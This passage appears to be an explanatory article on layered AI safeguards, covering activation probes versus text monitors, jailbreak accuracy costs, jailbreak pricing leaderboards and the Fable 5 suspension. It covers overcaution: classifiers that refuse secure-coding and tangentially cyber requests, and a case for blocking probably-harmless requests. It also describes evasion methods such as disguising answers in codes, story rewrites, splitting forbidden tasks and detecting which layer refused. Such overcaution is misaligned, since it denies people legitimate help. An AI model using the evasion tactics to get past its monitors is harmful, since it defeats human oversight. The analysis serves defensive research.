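|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, scores averaged | 70% | 48% | 99% |
| Attention probe | 2% | 43% | 88% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 2% | 42% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 9% | 21% | 6% |

The best probes caught nearly all the known jailbreaks, even though they read no answers and had no jailbreaks in their training data. Alfano and colleagues also report that most of their probe's detections came before the answer began, though some may have come while the model was reasoning. So the fact that Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe read only the prompt can't fully explain why it did so badly.

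The narrative rewrites were harder to detect. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once as part of a story, and the researchers checked that the model's response was still harmful. They call this adaptive red-teaming, but the rewriting model got no feedback from the probe. The chosen probe still missed twice as many of these requests as the prompted monitor. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

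The prompted monitor and the probe use the same network, but each did better on a different kind of attack. When the researchers trusted the probe's very high and very low scores and sent the uncertain 8% of requests to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. A model's activations can evidently contain information that the model doesn't use when asked for a verdict, and its verdict also seems to use information that the probe misses.

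### The design and training of the probe

The Gemini results also show how much the probe's design matters. The linear probe averaged its scores over the whole prompt. If a customer hides 20 tokens that score 10 among 100,000 that score −1, the average is still about −0.998. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but enough harmless text can still outweigh a short harmful request.

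The chosen probe first passes the activations through a small neural network. It then takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

score = max over t of (Σ α_j · v_j / Σ α_j), summed over the ten tokens ending at t

Here v_j is the score of token j and α_j is its learned weight. Harmless text elsewhere can't lower this maximum, so the probe missed only 3% of the requests in long prompts, even though it was trained only on short prompts. Google has since put probes based on this research into production.

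The amount of training data also matters. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on more than a million labeled pieces of conversations, each covering one request, action or explanation, and its detection was still improving at the largest amount they tried. The probe also updates a small memory at every token, so a harmless-looking command can score high if an earlier message made its purpose clear. With 10,000 pieces, this design did no better than one without a memory, but it gained more from additional data.

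The probe detected 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model prompted to act as a monitor. This comparison between activations and text is unfair because the probe was trained on labels made by the same procedure as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions. On isolated requests from another test collection, Kimi K3 and two other text monitors did better than the probe when all four had to keep false alarms low.

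Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe seems to have learned, in part, what kind of collection a prompt came from. When it scored random pairs of harmless prompts, one from each of two collections, the prompt from one particular collection had a 0.792 chance of scoring higher. The probe blocked under 2% of the harmless prompts used to set its threshold, but 26% of the harmless prompts in the main test. If it relied on differences in style between collections, an attack that changed a prompt's style could fool it while doing little to hide the harm.

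### How much depends on the generator

Vicuna is far smaller than Beam, so it may represent harmful requests less clearly. But size can't be the whole explanation. The Llama 2 model in this experiment has as many parameters as Vicuna, and its probe blocked 93 of the 100 requests with the fixed string, while Vicuna's blocked 22. Llama 2 has much stronger safety training, which may have made harmful requests easier to recognize from its activations.

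If so, safety training strengthens both the generator's refusals and the probe, and an attack that gets around the training may weaken both. A monitor that reads only text doesn't depend on the generator in this way, which is a good reason not to rely on a probe alone to decide what reaches the classifier.

### An experiment that would settle it

The studies differ in too many ways to show which explanation matters most. A better experiment would use one current generator and train two monitors on the same exchanges and labels. One would be a probe on the generator's activations, and the other a text-only classifier built from a copy of the generator. Researchers would set both to the same false-alarm rate and test each with and without access to the generator's answers.

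The researchers would then allow the same amount of effort to attackers who face no monitor, attackers who learn whether the probe blocked them, and attackers who learn whether the classifier did. They would run every exchange that produced a harmful answer through both monitors and directly count how many both missed.

If the probe missed many more of the attacks developed without a monitor than the classifier did, it would be failing with the generator. If the difference disappeared once the probe could read the answers, the cause would be the missing answer text. If the probe did badly only against attackers who had practiced on it, while the classifier held up against attackers who had practiced on the classifier, the probe would be easier to attack but would not share the generator's failures.

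The researchers should also grade how useful the harmful answers are, because an attacker may have to change the generator's activations so much to fool the probe that the generator may no longer give a good answer.

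## What an attacker pays to get past both layers

Disguising an answer can introduce errors that make it less useful, whether the monitor reads activations or text. If a customer persuades the kettle assistant to give the name plainly, the assistant only has to recall one word. If the customer wants it in code, to get past the output classifier, the assistant also has to apply the code correctly, and it may make a mistake. The customer could still guess "Larkspur" from a misspelling. Errors matter more in a long technical procedure, because one wrong quantity can ruin it and the person who asked for it may not know enough to notice.

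A second layer also increases the number of attempts an attacker needs, especially when they can't work on each layer separately, because a successful attempt has to beat both. Suppose one in 20 wordings persuades the assistant to give the name, and one in 20 disguises gets past the classifier. A customer who can work on each layer separately needs about 20 attempts for the wording and 20 for the disguise, which add up to 40. A customer who learns only that the whole attempt failed has to get both right in the same attempt, so the numbers multiply to about 400 if the two are independent. If the assistant also garbles half of its disguised answers, the total rises to about 800.

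### How much accuracy a disguise costs

Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74.2% right normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The first attack left it only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Neither attack used answers like "number seven," so their effect on accuracy is still unknown.

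The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers. If an attacker loses 42 points with one disguise and 25 with another, they can probably find a third that loses fewer.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss a name and a definition:

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

B is the share of questions the model gets right before anyone trains or instructs it to refuse them. J is the share it gets right under attack, counting only the questions it answers. For Opus 4, J was 56% lower than B under one attack and 34% lower under the other.

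J leaves out refusals, so an attacker has to multiply it by the share of questions the model answers to get the overall rate of correct answers. If an attack gets answers to 90% of questions and 30% of those answers are correct, it yields 27 correct answers per hundred questions. An attack that gets answers to only half the questions, with 70% of those answers correct, yields 35. A tester who counts only how often the model complies would rate the second attack as weaker.

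Answers to harmful questions are hard to grade, so Nikolić and colleagues trained or instructed versions of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmless mathematics or biology questions. They then attacked those refusals in eight ways and checked the answers against the known solutions. The worst attack reduced the model's accuracy by 92%, while others barely reduced it. Canceling the instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, so the losses came from the attacks rather than the refusal training.

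The researchers also tested a commercial model's own safety training by rewriting school mathematics problems to mention harmful subjects, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. Some attacks then got the model to answer over 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. The researchers measured this drop against versions of the same problems about unicorns and magic potions, so the strange wording alone can't explain it.

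The study found no clear relationship between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced accuracy, so an attacker can look for a method that works often and preserves accuracy. But these attacks only had to overcome a generator's refusals. None had to get past a separate monitor, so the results don't show how much accuracy an attacker would lose in getting past both.

### Whether better generators lose less

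A more capable generator should handle a complicated disguise more easily. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested this at Anthropic with 28 attacks, five sets of harmless science questions and five Claude models. For each attack, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with the most time to think, lost 7.7%.

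Much of the difference came from codes that only the stronger models could read. Performance fell more on tasks that require reasoning than on tasks that require recall. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a set of questions that mostly test knowledge of biology. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a task as an agent, a subset of the attacks reduced performance by 40% on average. The attacks may therefore still degrade long projects considerably, even when they barely affect single answers.

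Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement across three sizes of Llama 3.1, the largest with 405 billion parameters. The two studies may disagree because they used different attacks. Of the 28 attacks that Zhu and colleagues used, 19 relied on codes, which a better model can read more easily. The attacks that most degraded Llama's answers had another model rewrite the text around the question. The Llama models are also much older, so the study by Zhu and colleagues is the better guide to current systems, though it covers only one company's models.

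An average over 28 attacks can still be misleading, because most of them no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful biology requests. Some complicated codes got past the current classifier on 52% to 92% of the requests but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The automated attack that UK AISI described in February 2026 got past it on 92% to 100% and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Versions of that attack that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did not reduce accuracy any more than the other versions did.

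Zhu and colleagues suggest that the automated attack loses so little accuracy because it misleads the classifier without changing the question. If they are right, the loss of accuracy mainly affects attacks through the generator, which have to change the content to hide it. An attack on the monitor can leave the content intact and avoid most of the loss. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the loss when they argue that a model is safe, and their results support that advice. The loss may still stop people who improvise their own codes, but those people were already a smaller threat.

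### What an ordinary attack achieves against a stack

McKenzie and colleagues also measured how well layers protect against attackers who don't adapt to them. They built several stacks around Qwen3-14B, an open model larger than any of their classifiers. Each stack was allowed the generous 15% rate of false refusals mentioned earlier. They ran three ordinary attacks, each with repeated tries, on two collections of harmful requests.

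Most of the open guard models did badly, and many did worse on ClearHarm, a set of very dangerous requests with no legitimate use, than on a broader set. The best classifier was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model given instructions and a few examples. It beat ShieldGemma, a guard model that Google had fine-tuned from the same base. The 0% success rate reported earlier for the best ordinary attack was measured on ClearHarm, against the stack with Gemma 2 in both positions.

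The adaptive attack that raised this to 71% took 507 hours of computing on high-end processors. The version developed against a different stack took 15 hours and reached 33%. The layers also made the attack less effective, because the parts meant for the classifiers sometimes distracted the generator, which then gave less helpful or less relevant answers. Against the generator alone, the combined attack did worse than the best ordinary one.

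### Hiding which layer refused

The uniform refusals that McKenzie and colleagues recommend would prevent attackers from working on one layer at a time. In the earlier example, the kettle customer could then need 400 attempts instead of 40. One way to make refusals look alike is to have the generator write them all, including those that a classifier triggers. This takes a little more computation, and honest developers lose the information they use to send a blocked request to another model.

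Response times can reveal which layer refused, even when the wording is identical, if the input classifier refuses in a fraction of a second and the generator takes ten seconds. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest running every request through the whole stack, even after an early layer has flagged it. If the input classifier blocks 1% of requests of ordinary length, this gives the generator about 1% more work. A cascade saves computation by running its second classifier only on suspicious exchanges, but the extra delay can reveal that it ran. Running both classifiers on every exchange would avoid this, but would take about three times as much computation, based on the figures given earlier for such a system. A company could add an artificial delay instead, but that would slow responses for every user.

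Many products also show an answer as the generator writes it, so an answer that cuts off halfway reveals that a monitor stopped it. The company can avoid this by showing nothing until the answer is complete, but long answers then feel slow. The output classifier should still read the text as the generator writes it, so that it can catch harmful content before reaching any later text meant to mislead it. McKenzie and colleagues expect the version of their attack that reached 33% to fail against such a classifier.

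McKenzie and colleagues also advise companies to keep monitors and their close relatives private. An attacker who can download a guard model, or query it as a separate service, can practice on it without the company noticing. A company that follows this advice gives up the income and goodwill from sharing its monitors, smaller developers lose tools they depend on, and outside researchers can't check the monitors for flaws. If the kettle company uses a publicly available guard model, it can at least fine-tune the model on its own examples of leaks, so that it differs from the customer's copy.

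Secrecy has limits, though. In the experiment that reached 33%, the researchers developed the attack against classifiers built on Qwen3 and used it on classifiers built on Gemma 2, so hiding close copies of the target would not have stopped them. However, they tested versions of the attack on the target's individual layers before choosing the best one, which an outsider often couldn't do. Because of this, and because the two attacks used different methods, the difference between 71% and 33% is only a rough guide to the value of hiding the layers.

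### Putting a price on a jailbreak

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking four companies' leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, in 1,500 ways. Of these combinations, 1,000 were chosen at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The target requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

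Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so they tested in three rounds. A combination first had to work on four of eight requests in an area, then on half of another 24. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests for that area and counted any that succeeded on at least 75% as a universal jailbreak. The first round saves a lot of money because a combination that works on 20% of requests will pass it only about 6% of the time, while one that works on 80% will pass about 99% of the time.

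| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average spent per random find | Estimated cost of a first find, by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every area |
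| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every area |

The $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of a first find:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

The cost estimate rises when the successful combinations closely resemble each other, because ten variations on one idea are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated ideas. By this estimate, breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs more than $300 in every area, so the claim that both weaker models broke for under $300 depends on using the average.

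The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also describes $58 as enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every area. If that means a universal jailbreak, the full report doesn't support the claim. The report counts a jailbreak that works in a single area, and neither the random nor the expert search found a universal one for Grok 4.5 in biology. The red-teamer's combinations had produced ten such jailbreaks against the previous version, Grok 4.3, so the company seems to have fixed one area and left the others about as weak as before.

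### Where the $14,000 comes from

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, not an amount anyone paid. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one success. An attacker drawing at random would then need at least 333 tries on average, and the researchers converted that number of tries into dollars.

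The floor therefore depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If it had tried 10,000 combinations and all had failed, the floor would be about ten times higher, even though the models would be the same. We also can't use the floor to tell which of the two models is stronger. The true cost of a random search could be slightly above the floor or far above it, and a universal jailbreak of this kind may not exist.

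The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. The typical estimate for Gemini is $393 with eight requests per area in the first round, $285 with three, and $979 with 30. Under all these settings, Grok remains the cheapest to break, and Claude and GPT remain the most expensive. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successes that people identified but counted only about 2% of the failures as successes, so the true numbers of jailbreaks are probably higher.

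The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, because these cost too much to run on so many combinations. Such attacks matter most for the two models that had resisted fixed attacks. The prices cover only the attacker's use of the model, not the time needed to build FAR.AI's tools, the expert's work or the cost of replacing suspended accounts.

A universal jailbreak in this test also doesn't guarantee correct answers. The graders checked whether a response was specific, relevant and complete enough, but not whether it was accurate. Timm and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues' finding that capable models lose little accuracy under attack. This reasonably defends the ranking, but the evidence comes from Claude models, and the jailbreaks here were of Grok and Gemini.

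### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published the prices with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the standard, a model must have no known or easily found weakness to the tested kind of attack that would let an attacker reliably get its help with the five types of threat. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, which means they lack protection that competitors already provide. A model that passes may still be insecure.

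To meet the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend that developers monitor a model's reasoning and activations as well as its inputs and outputs, train it to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and test attacks in combination as well as individually. They attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses. That is plausible, but they tested finished products, so their results can't separate the protection provided by the generators from that provided by the monitors.

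### Other ways to measure the cost

Skilled attackers may run out of time before money. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's testing, Davies compares two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, and needed over seven hours to break the second. The team had still broken every model it had tried.

The time also varied within a single model, from about five hours for certain biological requests to about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' investment in defenses and only a little to more capable models. Hours of expert work usefully supplement FAR.AI's prices because they include the skill that the prices leave out, but they depend on the attacker and what they already know.

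Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons requests was 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 tries on average with Gemini and 71 with GPT. But succeeding once is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, so these figures don't show whether either model would do better or worse than its predecessor on FAR.AI's test.

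A jailbreak that takes little effort to find may be of little use if it provides nothing dangerous, while one that took a lot of effort can do great harm if its finder posts it online for anyone to copy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a rating that accounts for this by grading a jailbreak on the abilities it unlocks, how widely it works and how easily people can use it (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

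Attackers can also choose whichever model is cheapest to break, as long as it is good enough for their purpose. In FAR.AI's May 2026 tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attackers with little skill got past its built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). If that model can do what an attacker needs, the cost of breaking Claude or GPT hardly matters. The kettle company is in a better position, because a customer who wants the new name can't get it from another company's assistant.

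## How many false refusals each layer can be allowed

A company can make its assistant harder to attack by blocking more requests, but it will also block some ordinary customers. Extra layers have the same drawback. They make leaks less likely, because a leak gets out only if every layer misses it, but any one layer can block a harmless question.

Suppose the kettle company runs three monitors, and each misses 10% of leaks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, then

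joint miss rate = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

false refusal rate = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 3%

The stack lets through a hundredth as many leaks as a single monitor but refuses three times as many harmless requests. If the three monitors always made the same mistakes, the stack would miss 10% of leaks and refuse 1% of harmless requests, just like one monitor. Overlapping mistakes therefore increase missed leaks but reduce false refusals. The worst stack is one whose monitors miss the same leaks but block different harmless requests, because it misses 10% of leaks and refuses 3% of harmless requests.

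If customers will accept a total false refusal rate of only 1%, three monitors have to share it. Each is allowed about a third of a percent, so each will miss more leaks than if it were allowed the full 1%.

### Moving one threshold

How many more depends on how well a monitor separates leaks from harmless requests. Suppose the scores of harmless requests and leaks form bell curves of the same width, with the leak curve centered 3.6 standard deviations higher. The curves overlap slightly, so every threshold produces some errors.

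| Harmless requests blocked | Leaks missed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% |
| 0.33% | 19% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% |

As the allowed false refusal rate rises, stopping each additional leak means blocking more harmless requests. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 1% stops 20 more leaks in every 100 and blocks 90 more harmless requests in every 10,000. Raising it from 1% to 10% stops only nine more leaks and blocks 900 more harmless requests.

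One monitor that blocks 1% of harmless requests misses 10% of leaks. Three monitors that each block 0.33% would together miss about 0.7% if they were independent, but 19% if they always missed the same leaks, in which case the company would have done better with one. The earlier argument that a second layer helps whenever it catches something new depends on the first layer's threshold staying where it is. Under a fixed limit on refusals, that threshold may have to change, so adding a redundant layer can make the stack worse.

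The layers needn't get equal shares of the allowed false refusals. A monitor that catches many additional leaks for each harmless request it blocks should get a larger share. A monitor that only passes suspicious exchanges to a second monitor needs hardly any, because its false alarms add computation but don't themselves cause refusals.

Even a low rate of false refusals can bother many people. A customer who sends 20 requests in a session, each with a 1% chance of a false refusal, has an 18% chance of at least one. Because attackers are rare, most people who see a refusal will have done nothing wrong. If 10 of every 10,000 requests are attempts to get the name, a monitor that blocks 1% of harmless requests and catches 90% of leaks will block about 100 harmless requests and nine leaks.

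### Refusals that appear only in the full stack

These sums assume that layers don't affect each other. The seven-safeguard experiment in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent Vicuna 100 harmless requests, written as counterparts to the harmful ones. They counted a false refusal whenever a filter blocked a request or the generator declined it.

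With no safeguards, Vicuna refused eight of the 100 requests. The instruction reminding it to refuse harmful requests raised this to 39. The guard model and the better probe each raised it to 26, the majority vote to 20 and the weaker probe to 15, while the two token-based filters added no refusals. When the researchers tested the safeguards separately, 60 requests were refused by at least one. The combined safeguards refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself.

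Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the two safeguards that change how the generator answers, the instruction and the majority vote. Together they can produce refusals that neither causes alone. A filter that only blocks can't do this, so a company can safely add up the false refusals of such filters. It has to test layers that change the generator's answers together.

The researchers calculate that the safeguards would have refused 81 requests if they had acted independently, close to the 83 measured. But that calculation counts Vicuna's own eight refusals once for each safeguard. Counting them once gives about 68, assuming no safeguard reversed any of them, so the safeguards interacted more than the comparison suggests.

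On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection meant to reveal excessive refusals, the separate tests predicted a 90% refusal rate, and the full stack refused 398. Ordinary customers would see fewer refusals, because the OR-Bench prompts deliberately resemble harmful requests. As with the probe described earlier, a threshold set on one collection of requests can give a very different refusal rate on another.

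Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model cut the main attacker's success rate by only one percentage point but raised refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 83%. Without the guard model, the other six refused 82% of harmless requests and still let most attacks through.

### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

A company can have good reason to block a request that it thinks is harmless. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile if

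p × H > (1 − p) × R

If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, the company should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all requests near that threshold are innocent, which is why a careful company might accept many false refusals. This calculation is of limited use in practice, because nobody can say with confidence how much harm a cyberattack or a biological weapon would do.

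Anthropic's safety margin consists of requests it would prefer to allow but blocks to be safe. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited use includes ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. High-risk dual use includes writing exploits. Low-risk dual use mostly helps defenders, for example by finding flaws that other models can already find. Benign use includes secure coding and debugging. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block all prohibited and high-risk requests, and the safety margin included much of the low-risk category and some benign requests.

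A margin can also stop a disguised request from getting through. Suppose the kettle classifier gives requests for the secret name a score of 0.9 and general questions about the launch, which the company would answer, a score of 0.7. A customer finds a disguise that lowers every score by 0.25. With a threshold of 0.8, the request for the name falls to 0.65 and gets through. With a threshold of 0.6, the classifier still blocks it, and the disguise gets only the general questions through, so the customer learns nothing that the company wanted to hide.

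This works only if the disguise is weak, because one that lowers scores by 0.35 gets the name past either threshold. A wide margin also creates bypasses, since nobody would need a disguise to ask about the launch if the threshold were 0.8.

A company can reduce R, and so justify a wider margin, by sending blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. At launch, Fable 5 sent them to Claude Opus 4.8. The kettle company could use a second assistant with no access to the launch plans. A customer whose question about descaling was wrongly blocked would still get an answer, and nobody could get the name from an assistant that doesn't have it. But the second assistant would be no use to staff who needed help with the launch.

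### Fable 5's first three weeks

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic described the classifiers as stricter than ideal and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. If each session contained 20 requests and the blocks were independent, the classifiers would block at most about 0.26% of requests.

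An average over all users reveals little about those the classifiers affected most. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that the model rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related," even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, found that asking it to write secure code was enough to trigger a refusal.

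The strict safeguards made Fable 5 hard to attack. According to Anthropic, an outside bounty program found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although UK AISI made progress toward one in a brief test. Amazon researchers then got past the safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On June 12, the US government issued an export-control order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

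Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. The company later reported that many less capable models could find the same flaws. All eight it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

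One of those eight was Opus 4.8, the model that received Fable 5's blocked requests. If the classifier had worked as intended, the system would have passed the request to a model that could do the same work. Anthropic was judging its own product, and its comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. But it named the models, so others could check the claim.

### The government's reasons

Most public information about the government's reasoning comes from others. According to Anthropic, the order cited national security without giving details. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* says the concern was the models' cybersecurity abilities and that Amazon's discovery reportedly prompted the order. When the government lifted the order on June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5." A letter from Lutnick reportedly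 says the company agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on future releases and tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The failure of the old safeguards had reportedly prompted the order.

There is still a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so the classifiers did much to keep Mythos's abilities from the public. A technique that gets one blocked request through might also work on much worse ones, and three days after the launch nobody could rule that out.

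The order also hurt defenders. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse it, arguing that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap. A short pause to find out how far the technique reached would have been easier to justify than an order that didn't specify what Anthropic had to fix.

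Access returned on July 1, after Anthropic had retrained a classifier to block the technique. The retraining caused the extra false alarms in coding mentioned earlier. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, so programmers faced more false refusals because of a change that probably did little for security, though it helped bring the product back.

The episode may also have affected other companies' incentives. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety. If a minor bypass can lead to a product being taken off the market, H has to include that cost, and a company has a reason to widen its margin even where the extra blocking prevents no harm.

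### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic responded by drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak in four areas.

| Area | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow |
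| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the jailbreak into an attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | An attacker can easily obtain the technique |

The total gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak 0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have received a higher severity rating than the same jailbreak today. It would now rate 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak's severity can therefore fall even if nobody fixes it, once other tools can find the same flaws.

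The June bypass would apparently rate 0 on this scale, because weaker models could do everything in the report. That rating is convenient for Anthropic, whose scale it is, although Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, is also a partner in the work.

A more serious problem is that testers may stop once they have shown that a technique works, often on an easy task, even though the same technique might find flaws that no other model can. If assessors see no capability gain in the easy example, they stop before considering breadth. They should try a technique on harder tasks before scoring it zero. The draft does let them raise a provisional level when the scores seem to underestimate the danger.

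### Narrowing the margin

With the bell curves in the earlier example, the company could reduce false refusals only by missing more leaks. Retraining a classifier can avoid this tradeoff by moving the curves farther apart. If they were about 4.2 standard deviations apart instead of 3.6, the monitor could cut false refusals from 1% to 0.15% and still miss 10% of leaks.

That is an 85% cut, the same cut Anthropic reported in August for biology requests that Fable 5 diverted to a weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. But it gave no miss rates for the old and new versions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from looser rules.

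Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design after the update. Harmless and dangerous questions in these fields are hard to tell apart. For example, scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic defends the broader block at launch by saying the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. That seems a fair trade for programmers, who got the model sooner, but biologists got little from it until August.

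With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic began letting anyone use the model to find flaws in source code, according to its *System Card* (2026). Its classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* gives the company's figure of a 60% reduction in false positives. The classifiers still trigger more often than those on Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider margin for the model with stronger cyber abilities.

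The new rules make the June order look stranger, because within three months of the order, much of what the Amazon researchers had obtained through a bypass seems to have become permitted use. When Gray Swan's automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws and, in some cases, write inputs demonstrating them, Anthropic noted that its policy permits both.

Permitted requests can still be useful to an attacker. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. But in ten sessions its testers split a forbidden task into requests that the rules allow, and four ended with a working exploit. Each of the four needed a second, weaker model for critical steps, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own. A wider margin might have blocked some of these requests, along with the same requests from honest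 developers.

Access programs let a company use different margins for different people. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access with less blocking for approved security professionals, while the general models still blocked most cyber work. Verification lowers p in the earlier formula. If approved users are a hundred times less likely to be attackers, the same request from one of them is about a hundred times less likely to be harmful, and many requests in the margin become worth answering.

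Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. This figure cannot be combined with September's 60% reduction, which was in false positives rather than in all blocked requests.

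### What a better-trained generator would have saved

The monitors allowed Anthropic to release Fable 5 in June and then change the biology and cybersecurity limits separately. But Anthropic relied on them so heavily that it made them very strict, and a small bypass raised doubts about the whole product.

Better training of the generator probably wouldn't have prevented the June episode. If the technique exposed only routine defensive work, as Anthropic says, a well-trained model should have been willing to do that work. But training could have allowed a narrower margin. Suppose the kettle company wants at most 1% of leaks to get out. In the table of thresholds, a monitor alone has to block 10% of harmless requests to do this. If the generator refuses nine out of ten of the leaks that the monitor would miss, the monitor can miss 10% of leaks and needs to block only 1% of harmless requests.

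The generator's own false refusals need not use up that saving. Anthropic tested its models without classifiers on requests in 16 policy areas. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects and responded harmlessly to about 97% of harmful ones. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 0% and 94.7%. With the standing instructions used on Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.5% of harmful requests but refused 0.34% of harmless ones.

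However, these were plain requests, not jailbreaks, so the figures don't show how often the generator would refuse an attack that had already fooled the classifiers. That rate determines how much less strict the monitor can be. If the same disguise fools both layers, the monitor still has to be as strict as before.

Training also can't establish who is asking. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. More training might correct this, but a model that rejected every such claim would also turn away honest testers. Anthropic says that even some prohibited techniques, such as ways to avoid detection, are part of defenders' regular work.
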